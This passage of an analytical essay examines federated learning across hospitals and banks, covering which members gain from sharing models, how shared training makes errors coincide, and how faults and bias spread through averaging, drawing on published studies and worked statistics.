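The number of patients isn't the only factor that matters. In *Explainable, federated deep learning model predicts disease progression risk*, Pisula, Helbig and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on slides from 157 patients in Cologne to predict whether a common skin cancer would return or spread. Its AUROC was 0.92 on other patients from Cologne and 0.90 in Bonn, but 0.46 in Munich, slightly worse than chance. The patients were broadly similar, but the Munich slides looked different, possibly because the laboratory there processed tissue differently.

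They then trained a model across all three hospitals. Performance rose by 63% in Munich, to an AUROC of about 0.75, and fell by at most 2% in Cologne and Bonn. The 63% is a gain over Cologne's model, which scored 0.46 in Munich, so it shows how much a hospital can gain by contributing to a model instead of just receiving one. It doesn't show whether Munich would have done as well with a model trained only on its own 51 patients.

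Bhalla and colleagues' results are weaker than their abstract suggests. They had scans of 546 patients with pancreatic cancer and trained models to detect whether the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Besides plain averaging, they tried their own method, which gives a hospital less weight if its mix of cases is lopsided or its model has drifted from the shared one. The abstract claims this method was superior in all three hospitals.

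They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of patients with spread and the share of patients without spread whom the model correctly classifies. A model that predicts spread for every patient scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

| Hospital | Its own model | Plain averaging | Bhalla and colleagues' method | Pooled records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 0.386 | 0.477 | 0.418 | 0.554 |
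| Göttingen | 0.577 | 0.459 | 0.706 | 0.692 |
| Bonn | 0.500 | 0.442 | 0.596 | 0.523 |
| All three | – | 0.461 | 0.587 | 0.601 |

The new method beat plain averaging in Göttingen and Bonn, but in Berlin it did worse than both plain averaging and guessing. The percentages for Berlin imply that its test group included only ten patients without spread, and that the model correctly identified two of them. With so few patients, a single case moves Berlin's score by 0.05, so the good results from the other hospitals are also uncertain.

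Plain averaging, the standard method, produced a model that performed worse at Göttingen and Bonn than the hospitals' own models. According to the figures for the separate hospitals, it correctly identified only one of the 34 patients without spread. Even the model trained on pooled records scored only 0.601. The scans may contain little information about the lymph nodes, in which case no method of combining models would help much.

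Schoenpflug and colleagues found a small member that was better off alone. One of their models marks the tumour areas on a slide. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses tumour or marks healthy tissue. The shared model did best across the slides of all three members. But the smallest member, with nine cases against the others' 13 and 34, had trained a model alone that scored 0.11 higher than the shared one on that member's slides. Those slides were unusual, and the other two members' own models scored below 0.35 on them. The small hospitals in Brazil gained most on average, but this member did worse with the shared model, apparently because its slides were too unlike the others'.

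### Past records and live use

All the hospital results so far come from tests on past cases, but some of the training was done over real connections between institutions, which is uncommon. Denissen and colleagues write that only a few groups have managed this in brain imaging, mostly to outline tumours, and that access to more data improved a model there. A 2022 brain-tumour project involved 71 institutions.

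Denissen and colleagues' own network, which links Brussels, Greifswald and Prague, had mixed results. They first trained a model to estimate people's ages from public brain scans. The average error was 6.08 years when the scans stayed at the three sites and 7.02 years when the researchers pooled them, so keeping the data apart did not reduce accuracy. They then adapted a model to predict the mental speed of patients with multiple sclerosis. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.50 in Prague, which had the most scans. It was 0.25 in Brussels, which had the fewest, and that result could be due to chance. Without a model trained only in Brussels, it is unclear whether Brussels gained from taking part.

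Larger projects have yet to report gains. The Cancer AI Alliance links four leading American cancer centres. *Cancer AI Alliance debuts cancer research platform* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported that the platform launched with eight projects and data from more than a million patients. Fred Hutch (2026), one of the four centres, describes a project to predict which patients need early radiation to prevent bone damage. Each centre will train the model on about 70% of its records and test it on the rest. Clemens Grassberger, who is building the model, hoped to have it running within months but said he had seen many approaches fail in the last 15 years.

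In finance, the main claim that members gain from shared learning comes from Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. Swift and 13 financial institutions used federated learning to train a fraud detector on ten million artificial transactions. Swift (2025) reports that the detector was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data.

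"Twice as effective" could mean that the detector caught 80 frauds in 100 instead of 40, or ten instead of five. Swift's announcement doesn't include the rates, or the number of honest payments that the detector flagged by mistake. A detector can catch many more frauds simply by flagging many more payments. The test also used artificial transactions, and whoever generates them decides how closely fraud at one bank resembles fraud at another. In the hospital studies, this kind of similarity had a large effect on whether sharing helped. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions.

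Swift has a separate project that does use real payments, a fraud model that it said it would train on traffic across its own network and eventually offer to more than 500 customers. Because this is a vendor's model, its results would not show what banks gain from federated learning.

### Why a large member may stay out

A little statistics explains why size and similarity both matter. Suppose each hospital wants to estimate a single number, such as the average temperature of its patients with sepsis. If hospital $k$ has $n_k$ patients and works alone, its expected squared error is $\sigma^2/n_k$, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much patients vary. If it uses the average over all $n$ patients in the network, the error from limited data shrinks to $\sigma^2/n$. But the hospital's true value may differ from the network's by some gap $d_k$, which adds $d_k^2$ to the error. The hospital therefore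 gains only if

$$d_k^2 < \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_k} - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

In a network with 10,000 patients and $\sigma = 1$, a hospital with 100 patients gains as long as its gap is below about 0.1, while a hospital with 5,000 patients gains only if its gap is below 0.01. The larger hospital's gap will tend to be smaller, because its own patients make up half the average, but its limit is a tenth as large. The trade-off applies only roughly to real models, which estimate far more than one number, but it fits most of the results. Small Brazilian hospitals had much to gain, and the large Florida hospitals had little. The member with the unusual slides was small, but its gap was still too wide for it to gain.

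A large member also has to pay for computers, staff and legal work, and may wait weeks for slower partners. Most of the knowledge in the shared model may come from the large member's records, and competitors may get some of the benefit. For example, a small bank that joins a fraud network can get a detector trained largely on frauds against big banks, which reduces the big banks' advantage in detecting fraud.

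Large institutions also join. Swift listed HSBC, Deutsche Bank and BNY Mellon among the participants when it announced its experiment. A big bank may have seen few examples of a new kind of fraud that has so far hit banks elsewhere. A cancer centre with hundreds of thousands of patients may have only a handful with a particular rare tumour, which puts it in the same position as a small member for that tumour. Rare cancers are one of the Cancer AI Alliance's stated aims, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Launch Projects Under the Cancer AI Alliance* (2025). A hospital that expects its patients to change, perhaps because of an upcoming merger, might also accept a model that performs slightly worse today but works on a wider range of people.

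For common conditions, small members usually need the large member much more than it needs them. In the Chinese sepsis study, the two smaller hospitals would have had only 82 training cases between them without the largest hospital.

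## Why shared learning makes errors coincide

A small hospital that adopts a model trained mostly on a large neighbour's patients will often make fewer mistakes than it did alone, but the neighbour will also make many of the mistakes that remain. A network of such hospitals can therefore make fewer errors in total and still be more likely to fail everywhere at once.

### Fewer errors, larger failures

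Suppose a researcher sends one patient's record to the sepsis models of all ten hospitals and counts how many get it wrong. If each of $n$ models errs with probability $p$, an average of $np$ will be wrong, however closely the models resemble one another. The spread around that average depends on $r$, the correlation between the errors of any two models. It is 0 when one model's error makes another's no more likely, and 1 when the two always err together. If $S$ is the number of models in error, then

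$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = n\,p\,(1-p)\,\big[1+(n-1)\,r\big]$$

The part before the square bracket is the variance for independent models. The bracket adds the effect of correlation between each pair of models. Ten models form many pairs, so even a small correlation has a large effect on the variance. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any real hospital network.

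| | Ten separate models | Ten models that learned together |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate $p$ | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Correlation $r$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average number in error | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Standard deviation | 0.95 | 2.15 |
| No model errs | 35% of cases | 86% of cases |
| At least five err | 0.16% of cases | 4.8% of cases |
| All ten err | 1 case in 10 billion | 4.8% of cases |

The last three rows depend on the pattern in which errors coincide as well as on $p$ and $r$. In the right-hand column, the ten models are assumed to share one draw in 80% of cases, so that all are right or all are wrong, and to err independently in the other 20%. This gives a correlation of exactly 0.8. All ten models then err in about $0.8 \times 0.06 = 4.8\%$ of cases.

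A manager who looked only at error rates would see an improvement from 10% to 6%. If missing a patient does the same harm whatever happens at other hospitals, the manager is right to be pleased, and the correlation doesn't matter. It matters when an error does more harm because other hospitals make it too, for example when one of them would otherwise have caught the mistake. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with three companies that each wrongly reject two of ten excellent job candidates. Each company's error rate is 20% whether they reject the same two candidates or different pairs, but rejecting the same two leaves those candidates with no job, while rejecting different pairs leaves everyone a chance somewhere.

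The table also overstates the added risk from shared learning, because separately trained models rarely have a correlation of zero. They learn from similar patients and struggle with similar cases. Under the shared-draw assumption, the chance that all ten models err is almost exactly $r \times p$. If the separate models had a correlation of 0.3, all ten would err in 3% of cases, and learning together would raise this to 4.8%. If their correlation were 0.6, all ten would err in 6% of cases, and learning together would lower this to 4.8%. Sharing makes it more likely that all ten err only if it raises the correlation by a larger factor than it cuts the error rate.

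### Same prices, different patients

The table describes models that all judge the same case. Ten trading firms that run one model are in a similar situation, since they see the same price at the same moment. If the model misreads the price, all ten firms make the same error at once, and their orders may then push the market in the same direction.

Hospitals treat different patients, so even if all ten run identical copies of the model, a patient it misjudges at one hospital probably has no close match at another that afternoon. In ordinary weeks, the model's weaknesses cause errors at different hospitals on different days, and the number of errors across the region stays fairly steady. But if one hospital sends a patient home and she seeks a second opinion at another that runs the same model, the second reading adds little.

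Hospital errors coincide in time when patients change everywhere, as they did when COVID-19 arrived. Suppose the shared model errs on 5% of patients in 49 weeks out of 50, and on 50% in the remaining week, when a new virus is spreading. If $p_t$ is the error rate in week $t$ and $p$ is its average, 0.059, then the errors on any two patients in the same week have a correlation of

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_t)}{p\,(1-p)} \approx 0.07$$

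This has a large effect across many patients, even though it looks negligible. If each hospital sees 100 patients a week, for a total of 1,000, the formula gives a standard deviation of 63 errors a week, compared with about 7 if errors were independent. The difference comes from the one bad week, in which the hospitals make about 500 errors instead of the usual 50.

Ten separate models might do no better against a virus absent from all their training data. But they might fail on different symptoms, which could leave at least one hospital with a working alarm.

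### When competitors share a ranking

Using the same model can also do harm in normal conditions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses two firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

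Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is always a level of accuracy at which each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever its rival does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

The firm that hires second bears the loss. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator, it would get that evaluator's first choice unless the rival had already hired that person. One of the theorem's conditions is that when two independent evaluators disagree about the best candidate, each evaluator's first choice is better on average than its own second choice, so the second firm benefits from an independent ranking. The other condition is that the second firm prefers a rival with a less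 accurate ranking, because that rival leaves better candidates available.

The proof considers an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it doesn't care whether to use it too. Let $U_H$ be the average value of the person a firm hires when it picks first with its evaluator. Let $U_{AH}$ and $U_{HH}$ be the average values when it picks second with its evaluator, after a rival who used the algorithm or an evaluator. Because the firm is indifferent, the total value when both use the algorithm is the same as the firm's total over both positions if it alone switched back to its evaluator:

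$$U_H + U_{AH} \;<\; U_H + U_{HH}$$

The right-hand side is the total when both firms use evaluators, and it is larger because each firm prefers a weaker rival. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers to use it, but the total is still lower than when both use evaluators.

The effect can be small. In one example with three candidates, the two firms lost about 4% of the total value. In another with three firms and four candidates, each firm got 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a standard way to describe noisy rankings, sharing an algorithm makes no difference beyond its accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which the second firm would do better with its rival's ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy.

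They left open how large the loss can get. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that when each firm chooses its source of advice in its own interest, the firms together still get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg wrote the earlier paper.) The proof divides the people whom the firms would hire in the best arrangement into two groups. Some already work for a rival that chose earlier, so the firms' total includes their value. The others are still available, and each firm could get at least as much value on average as it would from hiring its share of them by switching its source of advice. Since no firm gains from switching, the firms must already be getting that much. Their total is therefore at least the value of each group, and one of the groups must account for at least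 half of the best total.

The result holds for any number of firms and sources of advice, but it requires that no hire has negative value and that each source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Without the second requirement, the loss has no limit. Kleinberg and colleagues call their answer reassuring, although a guarantee of half the value still allows a large loss.

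The results in both papers depend on competition for the same people. Banks that pursue the same borrowers and funds that look for the same underpriced shares compete in a similar way. Hospitals don't compete this way, because one hospital's correct diagnosis of sepsis doesn't make another hospital less able to diagnose its own patients. For hospitals, the danger in a shared model is the joint failure shown in the table.

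### Shared data and shared models

Members of a federation rarely run exactly the same system, especially after local fine-tuning (further training of the shared model on a member's own data). Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed that partial overlap is enough. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that if decision-makers build their systems from the same data or models, more people will get a bad result from all of them. They call this outcome homogenization, and measure it by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate that independent errors would produce:

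$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail the same person})}{f_1 \times f_2 \times \cdots \times f_k}$$

Here $f_i$ is the failure rate of system $i$. An $H$ of 1 means that joint failures are as common as they would be by chance. For two of the ten hospitals that learned together, $H$ would be about 13.5.

Bommasani and colleagues tested the effect of shared data on datasets that included German loan records and American census responses. For the census, they trained three models to predict whether a person has a job, how their income compares with the poverty line, and whether they have health insurance. In one version, all three trained on the same people, and in the other, each trained on different people drawn at random from the same population. Shared training data generally raised $H$ across several types of model, although some comparisons showed no difference or the reverse.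 The gap in $H$ closed as the training sets grew. The error rates in the two versions were almost identical, so a check on accuracy would not have revealed the extra joint failures.

Checks by group would have missed these shared errors too. In the census data, $H$ for racial groups stayed near 1, while $H$ for individuals was clearly higher. The models tended to fail the same people without consistently failing the same race. A hospital network that compares error rates by sex or age could miss shared errors in the same way.

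The results for shared models were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues trained image models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some started from CLIP, a large model trained on images and text from the web, and others started from random parameters. The models that started from random parameters failed together more often, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that these models learned the same quirks from the celebrity photographs, the only images they had seen, while CLIP's earlier training on varied images made the other models less likely to do so.

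Among models with a common starting point, more adaptation generally meant fewer joint failures. Models that kept CLIP's parameters fixed and trained only a final layer failed together more often than models that adjusted all their parameters. For language models, however, a method that left 99.92% of the original parameters unchanged produced about as much homogenization as adjusting all of them. The number of parameters that two hospitals' models share is therefore a poor guide to how often they will err together.

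These experiments are indirect evidence about federations, since the systems in each had different tasks and did not exchange updates. Members of a federation share a starting model and, indirectly, their data. The experiment on shared data suggests that this sharing makes their errors more correlated. The experiment with CLIP suggests that broad data from many members could also remove quirks that each would have learned alone.

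### How often separate systems err together

Toups and colleagues measured how often commercial products failed together between 2020 and 2022. They compared three systems for each of three tasks, from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, on eleven data sets. On every data set, all three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken digits, the systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. With independent errors, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they failed together on 12.9%.

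Dividing one rate by the other gives $H$, which is 4.9. This ratio has to be interpreted with care because it can be much higher when errors are rare. On another set of recordings, the three error rates were 1.5%, 1.5% and 4.3%, and $H$ is roughly 200. Yet the other two systems both failed on only about one in eight of the best system's errors, compared with almost 60% for the spoken digits.

Across the data sets, the rate of joint failure was often about half the error rate of the best system. Under the shared-draw assumption, this implies a correlation of about 0.5. That is a rough figure for three products, and a group of ten would presumably all fail together less often. But it is close to 0.48, the correlation at which total failures among the ten hospitals would be equally common with and without shared learning. The three systems were presumably trained separately, but they had already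 lost much of the protection that separate systems are supposed to give.

Improving one system corrected few of the errors it shared with its competitors. When a company's product got better, only about 10% of the newly correct answers were in cases where both competitors had failed, although such cases made up 27% of the possible improvements. Amazon fixed 303 errors in one set of texts, but none were in cases that both competitors had also got wrong. Human judgement isn't necessarily more varied. In a test on images of skin disease, dermatologists' results coincided more than the models' did.

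The largest measurements for language models come from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among multiple-choice questions that two models both answered incorrectly, they counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer.

| | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
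| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

These percentages describe which mistake the models made when both were wrong. They are not values of $r$, which depends on how often both are wrong. For systemic risk, the kind of mistake can matter as much as the number of mistakes. For example, ten trading models that are all wrong do less damage if five buy and five sell than if all ten buy.

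Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often than other pairs, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on HELM. Accuracy had a clearer effect on HELM, where more accurate models chose the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Institutions that each pick the best available model may therefore end up with similar errors without meaning to. Kim and colleagues studied models available by early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

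They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from the 20 in the test, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so part of the 20% comes from models agreeing on correct rejections.

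### How much agreement is too much

The three wrong answers to a HELM question are often not equally tempting, but Kim and colleagues' chance rate of one in three assumes that they are. If most people who get a question wrong choose B, two unrelated models may both choose B.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) develop this into a general objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They argue that models agree "too much" only relative to a baseline, which the researcher chooses. Two of them had worked on the papers already described, Garg with Kim and Raghavan with Jon Kleinberg.

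Suppose two models each fail on 2% of easy questions and 18% of hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of each. Even if the models have nothing in common, they will fail together on about 1.6% of questions, because their errors cluster on the hard ones. A researcher who ignores difficulty would expect them to fail together on only 1%, since each model has an overall error rate of 10%.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a method from educational testing, which estimates how able each model is and how hard each question is. In simplified notation, the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

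$$\Pr(Y_{ij}=1) = \Phi(a_i\,\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is higher for easier questions, and $a_i$ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. $\Phi$ turns the total into a probability. To capture tempting wrong answers, they applied the formula to each answer option separately. Once the baseline included difficulty, the excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

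A more flexible baseline can always explain more of the agreement between models. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of joint errors, some baseline makes the models look independent. So a finding of no excess agreement may mean only that the baseline was too flexible.

Measured agreement also depends on which models are compared. In a test on predicting people's incomes, Jo and colleagues first analysed 40 models of one type, random forests, which should make similar mistakes. They found almost no excess agreement, because the method counted any question the forests got wrong as hard. The excess appeared only after they added other kinds of model, some of which succeeded where the forests failed. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect where it is most complete, and a regulator who examined only the members of one federation could blame difficult cases for errors that the shared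 model caused.

Toups and colleagues deliberately left difficulty out of their baseline. They argue that what is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another, or for a person, and they easily labelled photographs that all three commercial systems got wrong. Removing "hard" cases could therefore remove failures that a more varied set of systems would avoid.

Despite the objection, Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists among the Hugging Face models. With a richer baseline, these models fell into two groups that didn't match their overall accuracy or their strengths in different subjects. The groups seemed to follow the models' developers and model families. For HELM, Jo and colleagues can't tell whether the models are independent or so alike that the data contain too little disagreement to reveal the similarity.

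The variance formula also holds if the objection is right. If ten models all miss the same patient, the region has ten failures whether the cause is a shared flaw or an unusually difficult case. Suppose the correlation of 0.8 in the first table came entirely from differences in difficulty, and the models erred independently on cases of equal difficulty. If difficulty followed a beta distribution, a common choice for rates that vary, all ten would still err in about 3.2% of cases. The cause does affect the remedy, because using ten separate models would help if the shared model has a flaw but would do little if the patients are hard for every model.

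Studies that change only the amount of sharing are also less prone to this problem. When Bommasani and colleagues compared models trained on the same people with models trained on different people, the test questions were equally hard in both cases. A federation could similarly test its shared model and models its members trained alone on the same test patients, then compare the joint errors.

### A loss that more members cannot dilute

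An insurer that covers houses in many towns can expect fires in a few of them each year, and the more houses it covers, the more predictable its average loss. Adding members to a network has the same effect only if their errors are independent. The variance of the share of members in error is

$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{S}{n}\right) = p\,(1-p)\left[\,r + \frac{1-r}{n}\,\right]$$

As $n$ grows, the second term in the bracket approaches zero and $r$ remains. The standard deviation of this share is 9.5 percentage points for the ten separate hospitals in the first table, and would be 0.95 points for a thousand such hospitals. For the hospitals that learned together, going from ten to a thousand reduces it only from 21.5 points to 21.2.

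The minimum loss that Nagaraj and Lee derive for agents sharing a model arises in the same way. They write the harm done by agent $k$ as

$$L_k = a_k J + \xi_k$$

The common shock $J$ has size $M$ with probability $q$ and is otherwise zero, and $a_k$ is the agent's sensitivity to it. The remaining harm, $\xi_k$, is independent from one agent to the next and has mean $\mu$. If the average sensitivity is 1, then as the fleet grows, the average loss in the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes approaches

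$$\frac{M q}{\alpha} + \mu$$

as long as the shock is no more frequent than $\alpha$. The number of agents does not appear in this limit.

In their illustration, the shock has size 1 and a probability of 3%, $\mu$ is 0.15, and they look at the worst 5% of outcomes. The shock occurs in three-fifths of those outcomes, so the average loss there is $0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75$, compared with an overall average of 0.18. In simulations with up to 2,048 agents, this average settled at 0.752. Without the common shock, it would have fallen towards 0.15 as the number of agents grew.

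Nagaraj and Lee's parameters are illustrative, so 0.75 is not an estimate for any real bank or hospital. The theorem also assumes that a common shock exists, and doesn't show how often a shared model would cause one. Each agent added to their fleet is simply exposed to the same shock, whereas a new member of a federation also brings data, which might make the shared model fail less often. If that halved the probability of the shock to 1.5%, the loss in the worst 5% of outcomes would fall to 0.45, so the floor would be lower but still there.

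Using different models doesn't necessarily remove the floor on losses. In another theorem, Nagaraj and Lee give every agent its own model with independent losses, but let each agent's behaviour depend partly on what the others are doing. If agents follow one another more closely under stress, their losses rise together and a floor appears again. Suppose the average loss is 0.15 in calm conditions, when agents ignore one another, and that under stress each agent adds half of the others' average loss to its own, which doubles the average to 0.30. If stress occurs 3% of the time, adding agents can't bring the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes below 0.24. Nagaraj and Lee call the assumption that agents follow one another more closely under stress a conjecture, and they know of no experiment that has tested it.

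## How a fault spreads from one member to others

Suppose the second of the ten hospitals installs new record software that files sepsis after surgery under the wrong code. The hospital's training data then mislabels some surgical patients who had sepsis as not having had it. When the hospital trains its copy of the sepsis model on this data, the copy begins to treat recent surgery as a sign of low risk. After the next averaging step, a surgical patient in the seventh hospital is slightly less likely to set off an alarm. Someone who deliberately corrupts a member's updates can spread a fault the same way.

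### How much of a fault survives averaging

Averaging dilutes a fault if other members have records that contradict it. Suppose the parameter for recent surgery should be 0.50, the faulty records point to −0.30, and all ten hospitals are the same size. In a simplified version of federated averaging, each hospital moves the parameter part of the way from its current value, $w_t$, towards the value that best fits its own records, $w_k^{*}$. The new average is

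$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{a}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\,(w_k^{*} - w_t)$$

where $a$ is the fraction of the distance that a hospital covers in one round. The average stops moving when the ten pulls cancel out, at $0.9 \times 0.50 + 0.1 \times (-0.30) = 0.42$.

The other nine hospitals have cut the error from 0.80 to 0.08. They can't remove the rest by running more rounds, because the second hospital puts it back each time. If three hospitals had installed the same record software, the parameter would settle at 0.26.

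The dilution disappears when no other member has relevant cases. Suppose only the second hospital transplants organs, and the faulty parameter is the one for a recent transplant. The other nine have no such patients, so their training leaves the parameter unchanged. Each round of averaging moves it only a tenth as far as the second hospital's training alone would, but it eventually reaches that hospital's value, so the whole fault still spreads, but more slowly. A transplant patient who later falls ill near the seventh hospital would get the wrong estimate. Averaging protects members least in rare cases, which are among the main reasons to share learning.

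### Bias in a network of 51 members

In *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, Chang and Shokri (2023) studied the spread of one such fault, bias between groups of people. They treated the 50 American states and Puerto Rico as 51 members, each with census records of 1,000 people for training and 2,000 for testing. Small neural networks predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, had public health insurance, or had a job. Another task was to estimate the age group of celebrities from photographs.

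The main measure is a fairness gap. Among people who actually earn more than $50,000, it compares how often the model predicts this for men and for women. It makes the same comparison among people who earn less, and takes the larger difference. The gap ranges from 0, which is ideal, to 1. For race, the gap is the largest difference between any two of nine groups. Some of these groups probably had very few people in a given state, which may be one reason the gaps for race are so large.

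| Task and groups compared | Members train alone | Pooled records | Federated averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Income, sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Health insurance, race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Health insurance, sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Employment, race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Employment, sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Age in photographs, sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

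When the members trained together to predict income, the average gap between the sexes was about 35% larger than when each trained alone. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 78.5%, so a member that checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

Chang and Shokri conclude that federated learning adds bias of its own, because a model trained on the pooled records had a smaller gap. Their results support this for income and for the photographs. For health insurance and employment, the federated gap was the same as the pooled one or slightly smaller, and both were smaller than when members trained alone. The result for income by sex is less clear, because pooling the records accounts for 0.031 of the 0.052 increase, and the remaining 0.021 is smaller than the pooled model's standard deviation of 0.030 across five runs. The differences for income by race and for the photographs are larger relative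 to the variation between runs.

It isn't clear why the tasks differ. The states' mixes of men, women and racial groups varied more in the income data than in the other census data, which might make averaging work less well. But Chang and Shokri divided the photographs among members at random, and the gap still rose. The choice of averaging method doesn't seem to explain it either. Four alternatives to federated averaging gave almost the same gaps for income. A fifth gave smaller gaps but was less accurate than training alone.

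### Evidence that the bias came from particular members

A larger average gap does not show that bias moved from one member to another. Chang and Shokri point out that the shared model tended to widen the gap for members whose own models had a small one, and to narrow it for members whose own models had a large one. This is weak evidence that bias spread, because the same pattern would appear whenever a shared model with a middling gap replaced 51 different ones.

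A better test was to remove one member's update from the average in each round and measure how the gap changed at every other member. Removing an update from one of the most biased members generally made the model fairer for the others, while removing one from the least biased made it less fair. These effects accumulated throughout training. Local training at the least biased member narrowed the gap in each round, and the next averaging step widened it again.

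Chang and Shokri traced much of the effect to 104 of the model's 1,792 parameters, the ones that multiply the input for a person's sex. Local training at the most biased member made these parameters larger relative to the others in the same layer, and training at the least biased member made them smaller. Multiplying the 104 parameters by 0.1 in the finished federated model cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.05 and lowered accuracy only from 78.5% to 77.9%. Multiplying them by 10 raised the gap to 0.96 and cut accuracy to 67%. Changing the layer's other parameters had little effect on the gap.

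The fault would usually be harder to find than this suggests. The researchers knew which parameters to check because sex was one of the model's inputs. If a bank leaves out race but includes postcodes, the model can still treat racial groups differently, but no short list of parameters corresponds to race. The sepsis model has the same problem, since nobody at the seventh hospital would know that a coding error at the second had anything to do with surgery.

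Chang and Shokri also tried a medical task, using images of skin lesions from four centres. At all four, the difference in accuracy between men and women was larger with federated training than with training alone. At the third centre, it was 0.13 rather than 0.06. But the federated model was also 6 to 18 percentage points less accurate than the centres' own models, and its accuracy varied widely between runs. Averaging had largely failed on this task, so the result is weak evidence of how bias would spread through a working network.

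### Later studies

*Achieving Fairness Across Local and Global Models in Federated Learning* (2024) agrees that one member's bias can reach others whose data are not biased, and illustrates this with a single member's fairness before and after averaging. It also describes a case in which every member trained its model to be fair on its own data, but the averaged model was still unfair. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) claims that members with opposite biases can send conflicting updates whose average is more biased than any of them. If so, a shared model can have a fault that no member had, and searching for the member that caused it would fail. The paper adds that the privacy rules of federated learning make such problems harder to detect.

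One method in *Friends in Unexpected Places* (2024) sorts members into groups after an early phase of joint training. On an artificial data set, it tended to group members whose data were very unbalanced with members whose data were only mildly unbalanced, and the resulting models were less fair than those from another of the paper's methods. The paper attributes this to bias propagation, but that is an interpretation of the result.

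*FairFML* (2024), by contrast, found that plain federated averaging was fairer than both local training and training on pooled records for some sites and measures of fairness. The study divided 7,425 cases of cardiac arrest among four or six simulated sites and trained models to predict the outcome. Together with the mixed results for the census tasks, this suggests that sharing can spread bias or correct it, depending on the data.

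### Central servers and peer networks

With a central server, a fault that survives aggregation reaches every member in one round. A correction can spread just as fast. In a peer network, members share what they have learned with a few neighbours directly, so a fault has to pass from one member to the next and may die out before reaching them all.

The mathematics of epidemics gives a rough idea of how far a fault will spread. Newman's *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* starts with a map that links every two people who could infect each other, then marks each link the disease would cross. Everyone connected to the first patient by marked links eventually falls ill. The same method works for a faulty procedure that passes between institutions.

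Let $R$ be the average number of further members that each affected member reaches early in an outbreak. If members exchange procedures with an average of five others, and each recipient has a 30% chance of accepting a faulty one unchecked, then $R = 5 \times 0.3 = 1.5$. If a large outbreak occurs, it affects a share $z$ of the network, where

$$z = 1 - e^{-Rz}$$

The equation comes from the probability that a member escapes the fault. If a share $z$ of the network is affected, a member would receive and accept the fault $Rz$ times on average. When many members each have a small, independent chance of passing the fault to a given member, the probability that none does is $e^{-Rz}$, which must equal the unaffected share, $1-z$.

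If $R$ is below 1, each step of the outbreak is smaller on average than the one before. The expected number of affected members, including the first, is $1 + R + R^2 + \dots = 1/(1-R)$.

| Chance of accepting a fault unchecked | $R$ | Size of the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 2 members on average |
| 16% | 0.8 | 5 members on average |
| 19% | 0.95 | 20 members on average |
| 24% | 1.2 | 31% of the network, if it becomes large |
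| 30% | 1.5 | 58% of the network, if it becomes large |
| 40% | 2.0 | 80% of the network, if it becomes large |

Below the threshold, the average outbreak stays the same size whether the network has a thousand members or a million. Above it, the size of a large outbreak grows with the network. Even then, many faults die out early by chance. In this simple model, when $R$ is 1.5, a fault that starts at a random member has a 58% chance of causing a large outbreak. *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* shows that when some members stay infectious longer than others, this probability is wrong, though the threshold and the final size are still correct. This would happen if one hospital took a year to notice a bad procedure while others took a week.

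### When connections are not random

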